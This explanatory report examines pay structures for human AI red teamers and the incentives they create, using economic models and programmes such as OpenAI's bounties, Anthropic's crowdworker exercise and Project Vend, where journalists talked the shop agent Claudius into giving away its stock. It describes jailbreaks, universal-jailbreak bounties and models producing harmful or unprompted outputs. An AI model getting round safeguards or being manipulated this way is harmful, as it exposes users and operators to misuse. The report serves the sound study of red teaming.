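# Payment structures for AI red teamers and the incentives they create

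## What do AI red teamers do, and how are they paid?

AI red teamers deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly, to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had "red teams" that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted it for exercises in which they think like an attacker, and AI developers borrowed it from them, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Some red teamers are salaried staff of the company that built the system. Many are outsiders, who may be paid an hourly rate, a fixed fee, a reward for each failure they report, or a prize, or may be unpaid. These arrangements differ in what testers must do to be paid, and in where they give testers an incentive to look for failures.

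In one harmless example from 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in its office lunchroom. The model, nicknamed Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and answered customers over the office chat system. Staff amused themselves by talking it into bad deals. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) treats this as red teaming, since the flaws they found could cause problems in a real deployment. After many months the staff did this less often, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, and Anthropic offered the shop to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Within days they had nearly all the stock for free, including a games console, and the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, according to the Journal's Joanna Stern in an account carried by To Vima. The head of the Anthropic team behind the test was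 delighted, because everything that broke was something to fix.

Commissioned work involves more paperwork. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign. OpenAI first decides which risks to test and who should test them, then which version of the model the testers will get, since a model without its safeguards fails differently from the finished product. It gives testers instructions and an interface, and they write up what they find, usually in a set format that covers the prompts and the model's outputs, the kind of problem, a risk level, and the reasons for that level. OpenAI then turns some of the results into automated tests that it can run on later models.

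A finding is a report of a single failure, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The developer then triages these reports by checking them, ranking them and removing duplicates.

### Who does the work

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts red teamers by how they are paid, how much expertise they need and how closely they are tied to the organiser.

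Some red teamers are experts in a field such as medicine or security, and a developer employs them or contracts with them for that knowledge. OpenAI (2023) recruited a standing network of such experts, in subjects from chemistry to child safety. Members might work as few as five hours a year, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and had no guarantee of work on any particular model.

Outsourcing firms supply contractors, who work to structured guidelines. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) notes that many red teamers on project contracts get no mental health cover from an employer, though their job can consist of drawing out disturbing material all day. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) adds that red teamers must read harmful content and also play someone who wants it, and that there is little psychological research on the effects.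 Hourly rates may or may not account for these demands.

Crowdworkers take small jobs on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They tend to start with less expertise than contractors or experts, though Zhang and colleagues note that they can build it over time.

Volunteers work for nothing, out of curiosity, to learn, or because a system affects people like them.

Two more groups join on their own initiative. Bounty hunters are independent researchers who send findings to a developer's reward programme. Contest entrants compete under common rules over a fixed period. The best-known contest took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. WRVO (2023) reported that more than 2,000 people tested eight chatbots there, and that one student who had just reached the top of the leaderboard said he had never touched AI before.

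These groups overlap. The Journal's reporters were volunteers from Anthropic's point of view, but they had some material incentive, because anyone who got a price down to zero got a free snack.

Developers also use AI models as red teamers, and much recent research is about this automated testing. Models are not paid in the ordinary sense, so this report focuses on human testers.

### The forms of pay

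Hourly pay compensates red teamers for time worked, whatever they find. OpenAI, for example, promised to pay members of its red teaming network for the time they spent on projects. A stipend is a fixed sum for taking part, regardless of hours or findings. Per-task pay is for each defined unit of work completed, such as one conversation with the model. Crowdworkers are usually paid per task, while outsourced contractors may be paid hourly or per task.

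A bounty is a payment made only for an accepted finding. Acceptance depends on the programme's scope, the published list of failures it will and will not pay for. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) excluded most jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block). A bounty hunter can therefore do skilled work and find a real failure, but earn nothing because the failure is out of scope.

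A contest prize depends on how an entrant does against other entrants. A bounty can also depend on competition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved its main reward for the first person to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Partial successes could earn only smaller awards, at OpenAI's discretion.

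Early access lets a tester use a model before its release, and a developer may offer it instead of money or in addition to money. Credits are prepaid use of a product already on sale. Both cost the developer little cash, and their value to the tester depends on what the tester wants to do with the model.

The table sets these forms side by side. "Finding nothing" here means working honestly and coming back with no failure that the developer wants.

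| Form of pay | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | A real programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Time worked | The developer | OpenAI Red Teaming Network |
| Stipend | Taking part | The developer, though the tester bears the risk that the work runs long | A study at KAIST, a South Korean university, with people who had experienced stereotyping |
| Per task | Completing a unit of work | The developer, if it also pays for tasks that turned up no failure | Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue exercise, run with crowdworkers |
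| Bounty | The developer's acceptance of a finding | The tester | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty |
| Contest prize | Rank, score or being first | The tester, who can also find a failure and lose to a better one | The UK AI Security Institute's competition to break AI agents |
| Early access or credits | Admission to the programme | The tester loses unpaid time; the developer has given access and learned little | Project Vend at the Wall Street Journal (access); OpenAI's Researcher Access Program (credits) |

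### Easy, novel and severe findings

An easy finding is a failure that takes little effort to produce, often a variant of a known one. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and ignored other risks.

A novel finding is a kind of failure the developer did not know about. Ahmad and colleagues give an example of discovering a new risk from the testing of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation. Red teamers found cases in which the model began imitating the user's voice unprompted. Novelty is hard to pay for because it depends on what the developer already knows, which an outside tester usually cannot see. If two people independently report the same surprising failure, only the first report is novel.

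A severe finding is a failure that could cause serious harm if someone exploited it, even if that type of failure is already known. Developers set different thresholds for severity. For some failures of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm". It rejects jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

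A failure's novelty and its severity can differ, as two examples from the shop show. During the second phase of the project, staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Nothing like this appears in Anthropic's summary of the first phase, so it was plausibly new, but it was trivial because a shop can trade normally with an odd sign-off. Giving away the stock was about as serious as a failure gets for a business, but Anthropic knew of the problem long before the journalists arrived, because its own staff had got goods at a heavy loss to the shop in the first phase.

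The journalists' finding was useful even though the failure was already known, because it showed that the failure persisted despite new safeguards. Anthropic had added a second AI agent to act as the shop's chief executive, among other safeguards, and the reporters got everything for free a second time with that agent in place. Ahmad and colleagues list stress-testing existing safeguards as a purpose of red teaming, separate from the search for new risks.

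The effort a finding takes is also separate from its severity. The Irish Examiner's *9+10=21* opens with a student at DEF CON who spent a long exchange coaxing a chatbot into stating that nine plus ten is 21, a harmless result. An easy finding can be severe, which is arguably the worst combination for a developer because an attacker will be able to cause the same failure just as easily.

According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's AI bug bounty programme sorts findings into eight categories, headed by attacks that alter a victim's account with a clear effect on security. It adds separate bonuses for novelty and report quality.

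### What the 2026 review records about incentives

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), is the broadest survey of how organisers set up red teaming. It reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identifies thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. One is the incentives, which for human testers range from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

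Of the 38 manual exercises, an appendix lists twelve as offering money and two as offering something other than money, leaving 24 in neither group. These counts don't establish what share of exercises pay, because the reviewers had only public reports, and many of those may not mention payment. The 2024 survey found a pattern that would help explain the gap. Across six well-known exercises, organisers usually disclosed costs such as the hourly rate for crowdworkers, but not for teams of experts. If that still holds, pay is least documented for the most specialised testers.

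Some of the red teaming that the review classes as monetary also used non-monetary incentives. The KAIST study offered participants both payment and the thought of contributing to a good cause. In an Anthropic exercise, testers read in their instructions that their work could help safety measures keep pace with AI. The review also lists some incentives under other headings. In one competition, entrants scored higher for succeeding in fewer conversational turns and scored nothing if they exceeded a set limit. The review lists this under evaluation and resource limits, although the rule surely affects how people play.

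The review gives a range from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts. The KAIST sessions, at $38, lasted less than an hour, while the $2,000 paid for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals, so the hourly rates differ by a factor of about five at most. The higher figure is also an odd fit because those professionals were attacking ordinary computer systems in competition with an AI agent, not testing an AI model.

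The second half of the paper is an experiment that did not vary pay. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and rewrote them to name different harms at different levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI model, which attacked five models, including a copy of itself. The incentives row of their design reads "Not applicable" because the attacker was software. The paper therefore has no evidence on whether a bounty produces different findings from an hourly rate.

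It does have evidence of one obstacle to answering that question, which is that attack success varied with the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without, but the examples came with other features of the original texts that may explain part of the difference. Human testers might respond to wording more or less strongly than a model does.

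Of the five sets of instructions, two came from exercises with crowdworker pay, two from exercises with a fixed sum, and one from a competition with prize money. In real programmes, the wording of the instructions and the pay change together, so when bounty hunters and hourly testers find different failures, the instructions rather than the pay may explain the difference.

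## Why would the form of pay change what testers look for?

A developer that pays outsiders to test a model sees their reports, but it usually can't see how hard they looked. If a tester reports nothing after a week, the safeguards may have held against forty hours of skilled work, or the tester may have tried a few old attacks and spent the rest of the week on something else.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that must argue, before releasing a model, that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Its main evidence is how much time testers needed to get round those safeguards. If the testers don't try very hard, they get through less often and the model looks safer than it is. The paper suggests that testers may not try hard because they work for the developer,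 own shares in it and don't want to delay a release, or get bored. The hypothetical developer therefore gives its contracted testers no equity, pays them a bonus on top of a flat wage, and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

Some of what a developer wants is hard to measure even when testers are honest. One example is coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible failures the testers have tried, because nobody has a full list of possible failures. Feffer and colleagues point out that the organiser partly determines coverage in advance, since the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Within those limits, testers still decide how to divide their time. Careful negative results are also hard to verify. A report that a safeguard held through three days of attempts is useful to a developer, but a tester who did no work could write the same report.

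### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic approach to this question. It examines how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its first example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, paying factory workers per item can lead them to make more items of worse quality or to neglect the machines.

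In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort, only a noisy measure of some of its results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. An hour spent on one task makes the next hour on any task more tiring, so the worker puts each hour where it earns most. If findings earn something and coverage earns nothing, all the effort goes to findings, and raising the rate for findings won't shift any of it to coverage. The employer can make coverage more attractive only by finding a way to pay for it or by paying less for findings.

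Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example of this with a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor does that amount and, having no reason to prefer one split to another, divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all the effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

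The assumption about willing work seems to hold for red teaming, since plenty of people test models without pay. The assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part is more doubtful, because a developer can still fix what bounty hunters find even if they explore only a small part of a model's behaviour. That assumption fits better when the developer wants to claim that a model is safe, because such a claim is worth little if nobody tried most of the ways to break the model. So the strict result, that a bonus is always a mistake, probably applies only to some red teaming. Under weaker assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

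They also suggest splitting the job as a solution. In their model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. By that reasoning, a developer would pay bounty hunters for findings and pay other people by the hour to work through the dull parts of the list.

Tasks do not always compete. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task helps both. For example, a tester who keeps good notes while hunting for a bounty also produces some evidence of coverage, though only for the places where the tester expected to find something.

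### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester has 40 hours to spend on one of three kinds of search. An easy search takes 2 hours and succeeds 90% of the time. A novel search takes 10 hours and succeeds 30% of the time. A severe search takes 40 hours and succeeds 5% of the time. Expected pay is the number of searches that fit into 40 hours, times the chance of success, times the reward.

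| | Easy | Novel | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in 40 hours | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected findings | 18 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Expected pay at $100 an hour | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected pay at $200 per finding | $3,600 | $240 | $10 |
| Expected pay at $0 for easy, $2,000 for novel and $25,000 for severe findings | $0 | $2,400 | $1,250 |
| Reward per finding that would match $100 an hour | $222 | $3,333 | $80,000 |

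At $100 an hour, the tester earns $4,000 for 40 hours of work whichever search they choose. The pay gives them no reason to prefer one search to another, so they can follow the instructions or their own interests, but it also gives them no reason to search well.

With a flat $200 per finding, however, the easy search pays an average of $90 an hour, the novel search $6 and the severe search 25 cents. This gap matters even to a tester who would much rather look for severe failures, because doing so means giving up almost $3,600 a week.

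The obvious remedy is to stop paying for easy findings. That alone would make the novel search the best choice, but at $6 an hour testers would have little reason to stay in the programme. The tiered scheme in the table therefore also raises the reward for a novel finding to $2,000 and for a severe one to $25,000. The novel search is then the tester's best choice, worth $2,400. The severe search is worth only about half as much, even though its reward is more than twelve times as large.

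The reward for a severe finding must exceed $48,000 before searching for one pays more on average than searching for novel findings, because a 5% chance of $48,000 is worth $2,400. To match hourly pay, it must reach $80,000. These sums are large because, at these odds, a severe finding takes 800 hours of searching on average, compared with 33 for a novel finding and just over two for an easy one. Just to cover the tester's time, the reward for a severe finding must be 360 times the reward for an easy one. Whether real testers respond to larger rewards in this way is an empirical question.

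### Who carries the risk

With an $80,000 bounty, the severe search has the same expected pay as a week at $100 an hour, but few people would treat the two offers as equal. The bounty leaves the tester a 95% chance of earning nothing that week. A tester who took the bounty offer every week for twenty weeks would still have a 36% chance of earning nothing. The novel search is much safer, with about a 24% chance of an unpaid week.

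In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept it, and that extra pay grows with the square of the incentive rate. Similarly, doubling a bounty doubles the expected pay but quadruples its variance, so a developer that raises a bounty to make up for the risk also adds to the risk. The model's formula is only a rough guide to how much extra a tester would want, because it assumes bell-shaped noise, which doesn't fit a bounty that pays all or nothing.

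The developer can bear this risk more easily than the testers can. If it hires 100 testers for a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, it pays $400,000 and can expect five severe findings. If it instead offers each tester an $80,000 bounty on a separate severe failure, it expects to pay the same amount for the same number of findings. The developer's total varies somewhat, but in a typical week about 95 of the testers earn nothing. Those who can't afford that will leave or switch to safer searches, and those who remain may be the wealthiest rather than the most skilled.

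Real bounties are less predictable than the example, because the tester doesn't know the odds. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's rewards for people who report security flaws in its software. According to the paper, the link between effort and pay depends on skill, background, luck and whether there is a bug to find. Researchers have no contract covering their time, and most reports don't lead Google to log a product bug.

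### When only the first finder earns anything

Many bounties pay only the first person to report a failure, because a second report is not novel. Testers therefore also risk finding a failure and not getting paid for it.

Suppose ten equally skilled testers each spend 40 hours on the same search for a severe flaw, and only the first to succeed wins $25,000. (OpenAI offered this amount in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak in its biology programme, and doubled it that July (OpenAI, 2026).) Each tester has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Because the testers are equally skilled, each has a tenth of that chance of winning, or about 4%. Each tester's expected pay is therefore about $1,000, or $25 an hour.

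*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) gives the general formula. If *n* people search and each succeeds with probability *q*, each one's chance of winning is (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *n*. A lone tester would have expected $1,250, and nine rivals lower that by only about a fifth, because two people seldom succeed at once when success is rare.

Duplication reduces expected pay far more for easy searches than for harder ones. If ten testers all run the same easy search, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and each tester's chance of payment falls from 90% to 10%. At a flat $200 per finding, with ten testers duplicating one another throughout, the easy, novel and severe searches are worth about $400, $78 and $8. The easy search is still worth the most, but by a much smaller margin. Under the tiered scheme, the same duplication moves the severe search, at $1,003, ahead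 of the novel search, which falls from $2,400 to $777. Full duplication is an extreme case, however, because testers looking for new kinds of failure will often look in different places, where they don't reduce each other's chance of payment.

The calculation also assumes that the ten testers are equally fast. A tester who reaches the easy failures first collects nearly their full value, so testers have a reason to look for those early. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find the same incentive in a model of competing firms, which race to discover easy but less valuable projects. Firms in the model also take on some difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value. Prizes and patents may not correct either bias, because a full correction would have to depend on inventions that someone could have made but didn't. A developer setting bounties has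 the same problem, because it would need to know about the failures its testers passed over.

Testers can crowd onto the same target even when each reward exactly matches the value of the finding. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show this in *On the Direction of Innovation* with two researchers and two problems. To use invented numbers again, suppose one failure is worth $1,300 to the developer and another $1,000, and each tester has a 30% chance of finding whichever one they look for. If they split up, the developer can expect $690 worth of findings. If both go after the $1,300 failure, there is a 51% chance that at least one finds it, and the expected value falls to $663. But a tester who joins the other on the $1,300 failure expects about $332, against $300 for going after the neglected one, so both go after the first. Part of the joining tester's expected reward comes from winning a prize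 the other would otherwise have won, which adds nothing to the value the developer receives.

Rivalry also affects what testers tell each other. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms racing along a risky line of research that may be a dead end, with a safer but less valuable line to fall back on. A firm that discovers the dead end keeps quiet and moves to the safe line while its rival keeps wasting time on the risky one. A firm that has found nothing, and has seen no success from its rival, may also conclude that the risky line is hopeless and abandon it too early. The less productive firm gives up first. Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to disclose their dead ends.

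The loss from secrecy is arguably greater in red teaming than in drug development. A drug company's dead end is mostly a disappointment, but a tester's may be a safeguard that works, which the developer would like to know. However, paying testers to report dead ends is harder than in Akcigit and Liu's model, where firms learn for certain that a line of research is dead. A tester who fails to break a safeguard knows only that this attempt failed, and the developer has to take the tester's word for how good the attempt was.

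Gersbach and colleagues find that inviting more people to make up for all this can reduce the chance that anyone finds a failure. In their model, people differ in what a search costs them, and only those with low enough costs take part. Each extra invitation lowers everyone's chance of winning, so some drop out. In one example, anyone who searches is sure to succeed, but most people's costs are close to the value of the prize. Going from two invitations to four then lowers the chance of a find from 31% to 29%. The effect disappears when the search is hard enough, so it is less of a worry for severe failures than for ones that are easy to find.

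But even an unlimited crowd may find nothing. If nobody would search without pay, the number who take part levels off as the crowd grows, and so does the chance of success. In another of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, that chance stops at about 80%. It approaches certainty only if some people would search without pay, because they enjoy it or want the reputation. Gersbach and colleagues also find that a single prize gives the best chance of a find, though it isn't always the best choice once the organiser counts what it pays out.

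Some competitions reward the best result instead of the first. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models players who pay for each attempt and decide when a result is good enough to submit. If they can make unlimited attempts, their total spending equals the prize and each player's expected profit is zero, so players with more rivals stop sooner. With a $25,000 prize and attempts that each take $500 worth of a player's time, two players would each hold out for a result in the top 4%, which takes 25 attempts on average. Ten players would each settle for the top 20%, which takes about five. If the number of attempts is limited and each one is cheap, however, adding rivals can make players hold out for better results, up to a point.

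### Why a stipend rewards stopping early

A stipend pays testers even if they find nothing, so it gives them no financial reason to keep looking. Suppose the developer in the worked example pays $4,000 for taking part and expects about a week's work. A tester who works all 40 hours earns $100 an hour, while one who stops after two earns $2,000 an hour. If the tester values free time at $50 an hour, the full week is worth $2,000 after subtracting the value of that time, and two hours' work is worth $3,900.

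Neither a stipend nor hourly pay rewards results, but hourly pay covers each extra hour of work. Under a stipend, extra hours are unpaid, so testers cut long searches first. If the developer expects at least one report, an easy search is the quickest way to produce it. A stipend can therefore push testers towards easy findings, even though it pays nothing extra for them.

How far this happens depends on how much work people will do without further reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker gets some enjoyment from the job up to a limit, so a fixed payment is enough to get work up to that limit. The limit might be well past 40 hours for a curious tester working on an interesting model, but it is probably quite low for a tester trying the same forbidden question for the two-hundredth time. A tester who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to continue, provided the developer can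 tell good work from bad.

### What the example leaves out

The tester in the example cares only about money and free time. Many real testers also care about their reputation, and a severe finding with their name on it may bring them job offers or the respect of other researchers. If a tester values that recognition at $25,000, the severe search under the tiered scheme is worth $2,500 instead of $1,250, just ahead of the novel search. Curiosity can also lead a tester to search for severe flaws, or for something odd that no reward covers.

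Testers also differ in skill. A specialist with a 20% chance of finding a severe failure would expect $5,000 from the $25,000 reward, more than a week of hourly pay. Under the same list of rewards, the specialist would look for severe failures and the average tester for novel ones, which may be what the developer wants. A flat $200 reward would not lead them to search for different things, because even the specialist would expect only $40 from looking for a severe failure.

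The example also leaves out that testers notice when an approach isn't working and can abandon it before the search ends. Suppose testers can tell after ten hours that half of all severe searches are hopeless, and can then use the remaining 30 hours for three novel searches, worth $1,800. Starting with the severe search is then worth $2,150 instead of $1,250, and the reward needed to make it worth more than novel searches alone falls from $48,000 to $30,000. Developers could help by telling testers early whether a partial result looks promising. Testers also learn from easy findings, since a small failure sometimes shows where a larger one might be, and a scheme that pays nothing for easy findings gives them less reason to start with those.

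## What does paying for time produce?

OpenAI paid its testers for their time when it prepared GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 academics and other experts the company had hired. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 per person. If the whole team earned that rate, OpenAI paid its testers $50,000 to $200,000 in total.

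The testers found some severe failures. A chemical engineering professor got dangerous chemistry advice out of the model, and OpenAI used the result to block such answers before release. But several of the results that Murgia reports would probably have earned little from a bounty programme. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, questioned the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Noticing this takes someone who reads both languages and will compare many answers, none of which need be shocking on its own. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models, tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, but it kept pushing back. Sap's expertise makes this negative result fairly credible. Lauren Kahn and other security testers saw the model's answers become much safer over the test period only because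 they kept testing after the first bad answers.

OpenAI then made the arrangement more permanent with its Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay members for their time but published no hourly rate. At the rate most GPT-4 testers reported, a member who worked only five hours in a year would earn $500, so few people could have joined mainly for the money. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI said it might reopen them.

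Later accounts of OpenAI's outside testers do not say which of them belong to the network. According to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, OpenAI pays its testers, though some decline the money. One tester received five or six successive versions of GPT-4o over three months, with specific functions to check in each. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) still listed structured red teaming by outside experts among the company's methods, but gave no rates and did not mention the network.

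### Crowdworkers paid by the conversation

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise with cheaper labour between November 2021 and June 2022, recruiting 324 crowdworkers in the United States (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The 307 from Mechanical Turk got between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations with a model. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and got $20 an hour. Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15.

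The paper mentions no bonus for a successful attack, so a conversation in which the model behaved perfectly earned as much as one in which it behaved terribly. This is nearly pure per-task pay. Workers were paid at least $60,000 for 38,961 attacks, or about $1.54 each. They rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, so each success cost about $4.40. The same $60,000 would have paid OpenAI's GPT-4 testers for 600 hours, enough for between 15 and 60 people.

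Many of the attacks were not very useful, however. Some workers found a fill-in-the-blank template for getting insults out of the model and reused it with different words. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks per hour. At two sets an hour, a conversation lasts six minutes. A worker who spent an hour on one promising conversation would have earned less than $2. Most conversations ended within four turns, though the instructions asked for about that many.

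About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Per-task pay lets the most eager people do as many tasks as they like, which is useful if they are good at it. Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers, but the pay did not favour them.

The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. No worker tried to get the models to write harmful programs, even though the models had some training on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowd's work. The pay may not explain either gap, because the instructions were open-ended and did not suggest code, and Anthropic knew little about the workers' expertise. In some cases, for example, it could not tell whether a worker knew enough chemistry to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer was correct.

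We could learn little about the effect of pay by comparing the workers paid hourly with those paid per set, because only 17 people were paid hourly and they all came from a different marketplace, Upwork. The comparison is possible because the published data mark which attacks came from Upwork.

### Advertised rates and fixed fees

Two advertisements from 2026 give some idea of the pay and hours contractors can expect. OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Teaming and Prompt-Injection Security Expert* (2026), posted in June, offered $50 to $90 an hour for at least 20 hours a week and was open to applicants worldwide. The company sought people with a record of finding weaknesses in AI models. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026), posted in January, listed its rate as "$3545/hr", which presumably means $35 to $45 with the dash missing. Claru schedules sessions of three to four hours, and most of its testers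 work three to five sessions a week. At the presumed rate, they would earn between $315 and $900 a week.

These are offers, and actual earnings may be lower. An advertisement doesn't show how many hours a successful applicant gets or how long the gaps between projects last. OpenTrain AI also warns that candidates may have to complete a screening task, but doesn't say whether it pays for that time.

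Fixed stipends are harder to document. The clearest example is the KAIST study, which paid $38 per session. The sessions were short, so the organiser would lose little if a tester stopped trying halfway through. The incentive to stop early matters more when the fee covers a week or a month of unsupervised work, and the pollution auditors discussed below are a better guide to that case.

### What the hours are good for

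A developer that pays by the hour can tell testers where to look. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI pairs each area of testing with starting questions, such as whether a model's biases would matter if an employer used it in hiring. For structured testing, the instructions can also specify who the imagined attacker is. For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets testers choose where to look. Testers paid by the hour lose no pay by following either kind of instruction. Bounty hunters given the same questions would have a reason to skip any that seemed unlikely to earn a bounty.

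Paying for time can also mean paying for negative results. Claru requires testers to log every test in a set format, and says in its advertisement that unsuccessful attempts "still provide valuable negative evidence". A log makes a negative result easier to trust because the developer can see what the tester tried and repeat some of it.

Some expert work produces judgements rather than findings. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to test their own scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The experts then scored how useful its help would be to a novice and to someone like themselves. OpenAI classes this as separate from red teaming, but a red teamer often has to make the same kind of judgement when deciding how severe a failure is. A score showing that the model is useless to a novice is just as valuable to OpenAI as one showing that it is useful,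 so it would make no sense to pay only for alarming scores.

Repeated testing is another example. The GPT-4o tester who tested a new version every few weeks was partly checking whether earlier problems had gone away. A bounty programme that pays only for new failures would pay nothing for those checks.

Hourly pay gives testers no reason to search well or to keep investigating after a first success. Suppose a tester gets one harmful answer on the second day of a week's work. If the tester spent the other three days checking whether the failure also occurs in other languages or on related subjects, the developer might learn far more than from the original report. But the tester earns the same by writing up the one answer and spending those days on routine attempts. Per-task pay is worse, because follow-up takes time away from the next paid task.

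Hourly pay can reward slowness if the tester can bill for as many hours as the job seems to need. Developers can prevent this by fixing the hours in advance.

### Quotas, reviews and renewals

The simplest remedy is a quota, a minimum number of attempts or findings. A quota makes it harder to do nothing, but it brings back the incentives of per-task pay. If the developer in the worked example requires four findings a week, a tester will need about nine hours of easy searching, on average, to meet it. That leaves time for three novel searches instead of four, and not enough for a severe one. A quota of attempts avoids this problem, but a tester can meet it in an afternoon by reusing a template.

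In interviews with Ganguli and colleagues, people who had managed workers exposed to harmful content recommended paying for time, because strict quotas add to the stress of reading the material. Anthropic followed this advice for a second job, in which Upwork freelancers reviewed 1,000 of the crowd's conversations for at least $20 an hour. In a survey, the reviewers reported little distress and many said they enjoyed the work, but the survey was voluntary and came from the company paying them.

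Paying people according to the quality of their work is difficult because reviewers can disagree about that quality. Three reviewers judged how successful each attack had been, using the same five-point scale as the original workers. Agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It rose to 0.55 when the comparison left out the original worker and considered only whether the attack had succeeded. A bonus for attacks that a reviewer judged successful would therefore depend quite heavily on which reviewer the tester got.

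A developer could instead assess testers' effort by reading their logs. That requires skilled people with time to spare, and one GPT-4 tester told Sherwood News that the OpenAI staff running the process were "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". Reviewing logs also encourages testers to do work that looks good in a log, such as many varied attempts with tidy notes, although the best use of a day might be to think about one odd answer.

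A manager can more easily check work against a list, but a list can narrow the search. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked in red teaming or close to it. One was an outside expert on a government chatbot, whose team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. A team judged on whether it has covered such a list has little reason to look for harms that aren't on it.

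Renewal is probably the best of the three remedies, because a developer can judge someone's work as a whole without a formula. The hope of more work motivates testers more when they have a better chance of getting it. OpenAI said that in its Red Teaming Network it would choose people to fit each project and would "emphasize new perspectives" in later campaigns. New testers are useful because people tend to return to the attacks they know. But if the developer plans to bring in new people anyway, good work does less to secure the next job.

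Renewal also gives testers a reason to please the client, who may not always want to hear about failures.

### Working conditions at outsourcing firms

Research on red teamers' working conditions covers insecurity and stress more than wages. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsourcing leaves testers with weaker legal protections, less secure jobs and few chances of promotion. Employees of an AI company have more security, though they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task. Outside experts sometimes get recognition, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. The essay bases its warnings largely on the history of content moderation, in which social media companies hired outside firms to remove disturbing posts. The comparison is reasonable, but the essay doesn't survey red teamers or measure how common these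 conditions are.

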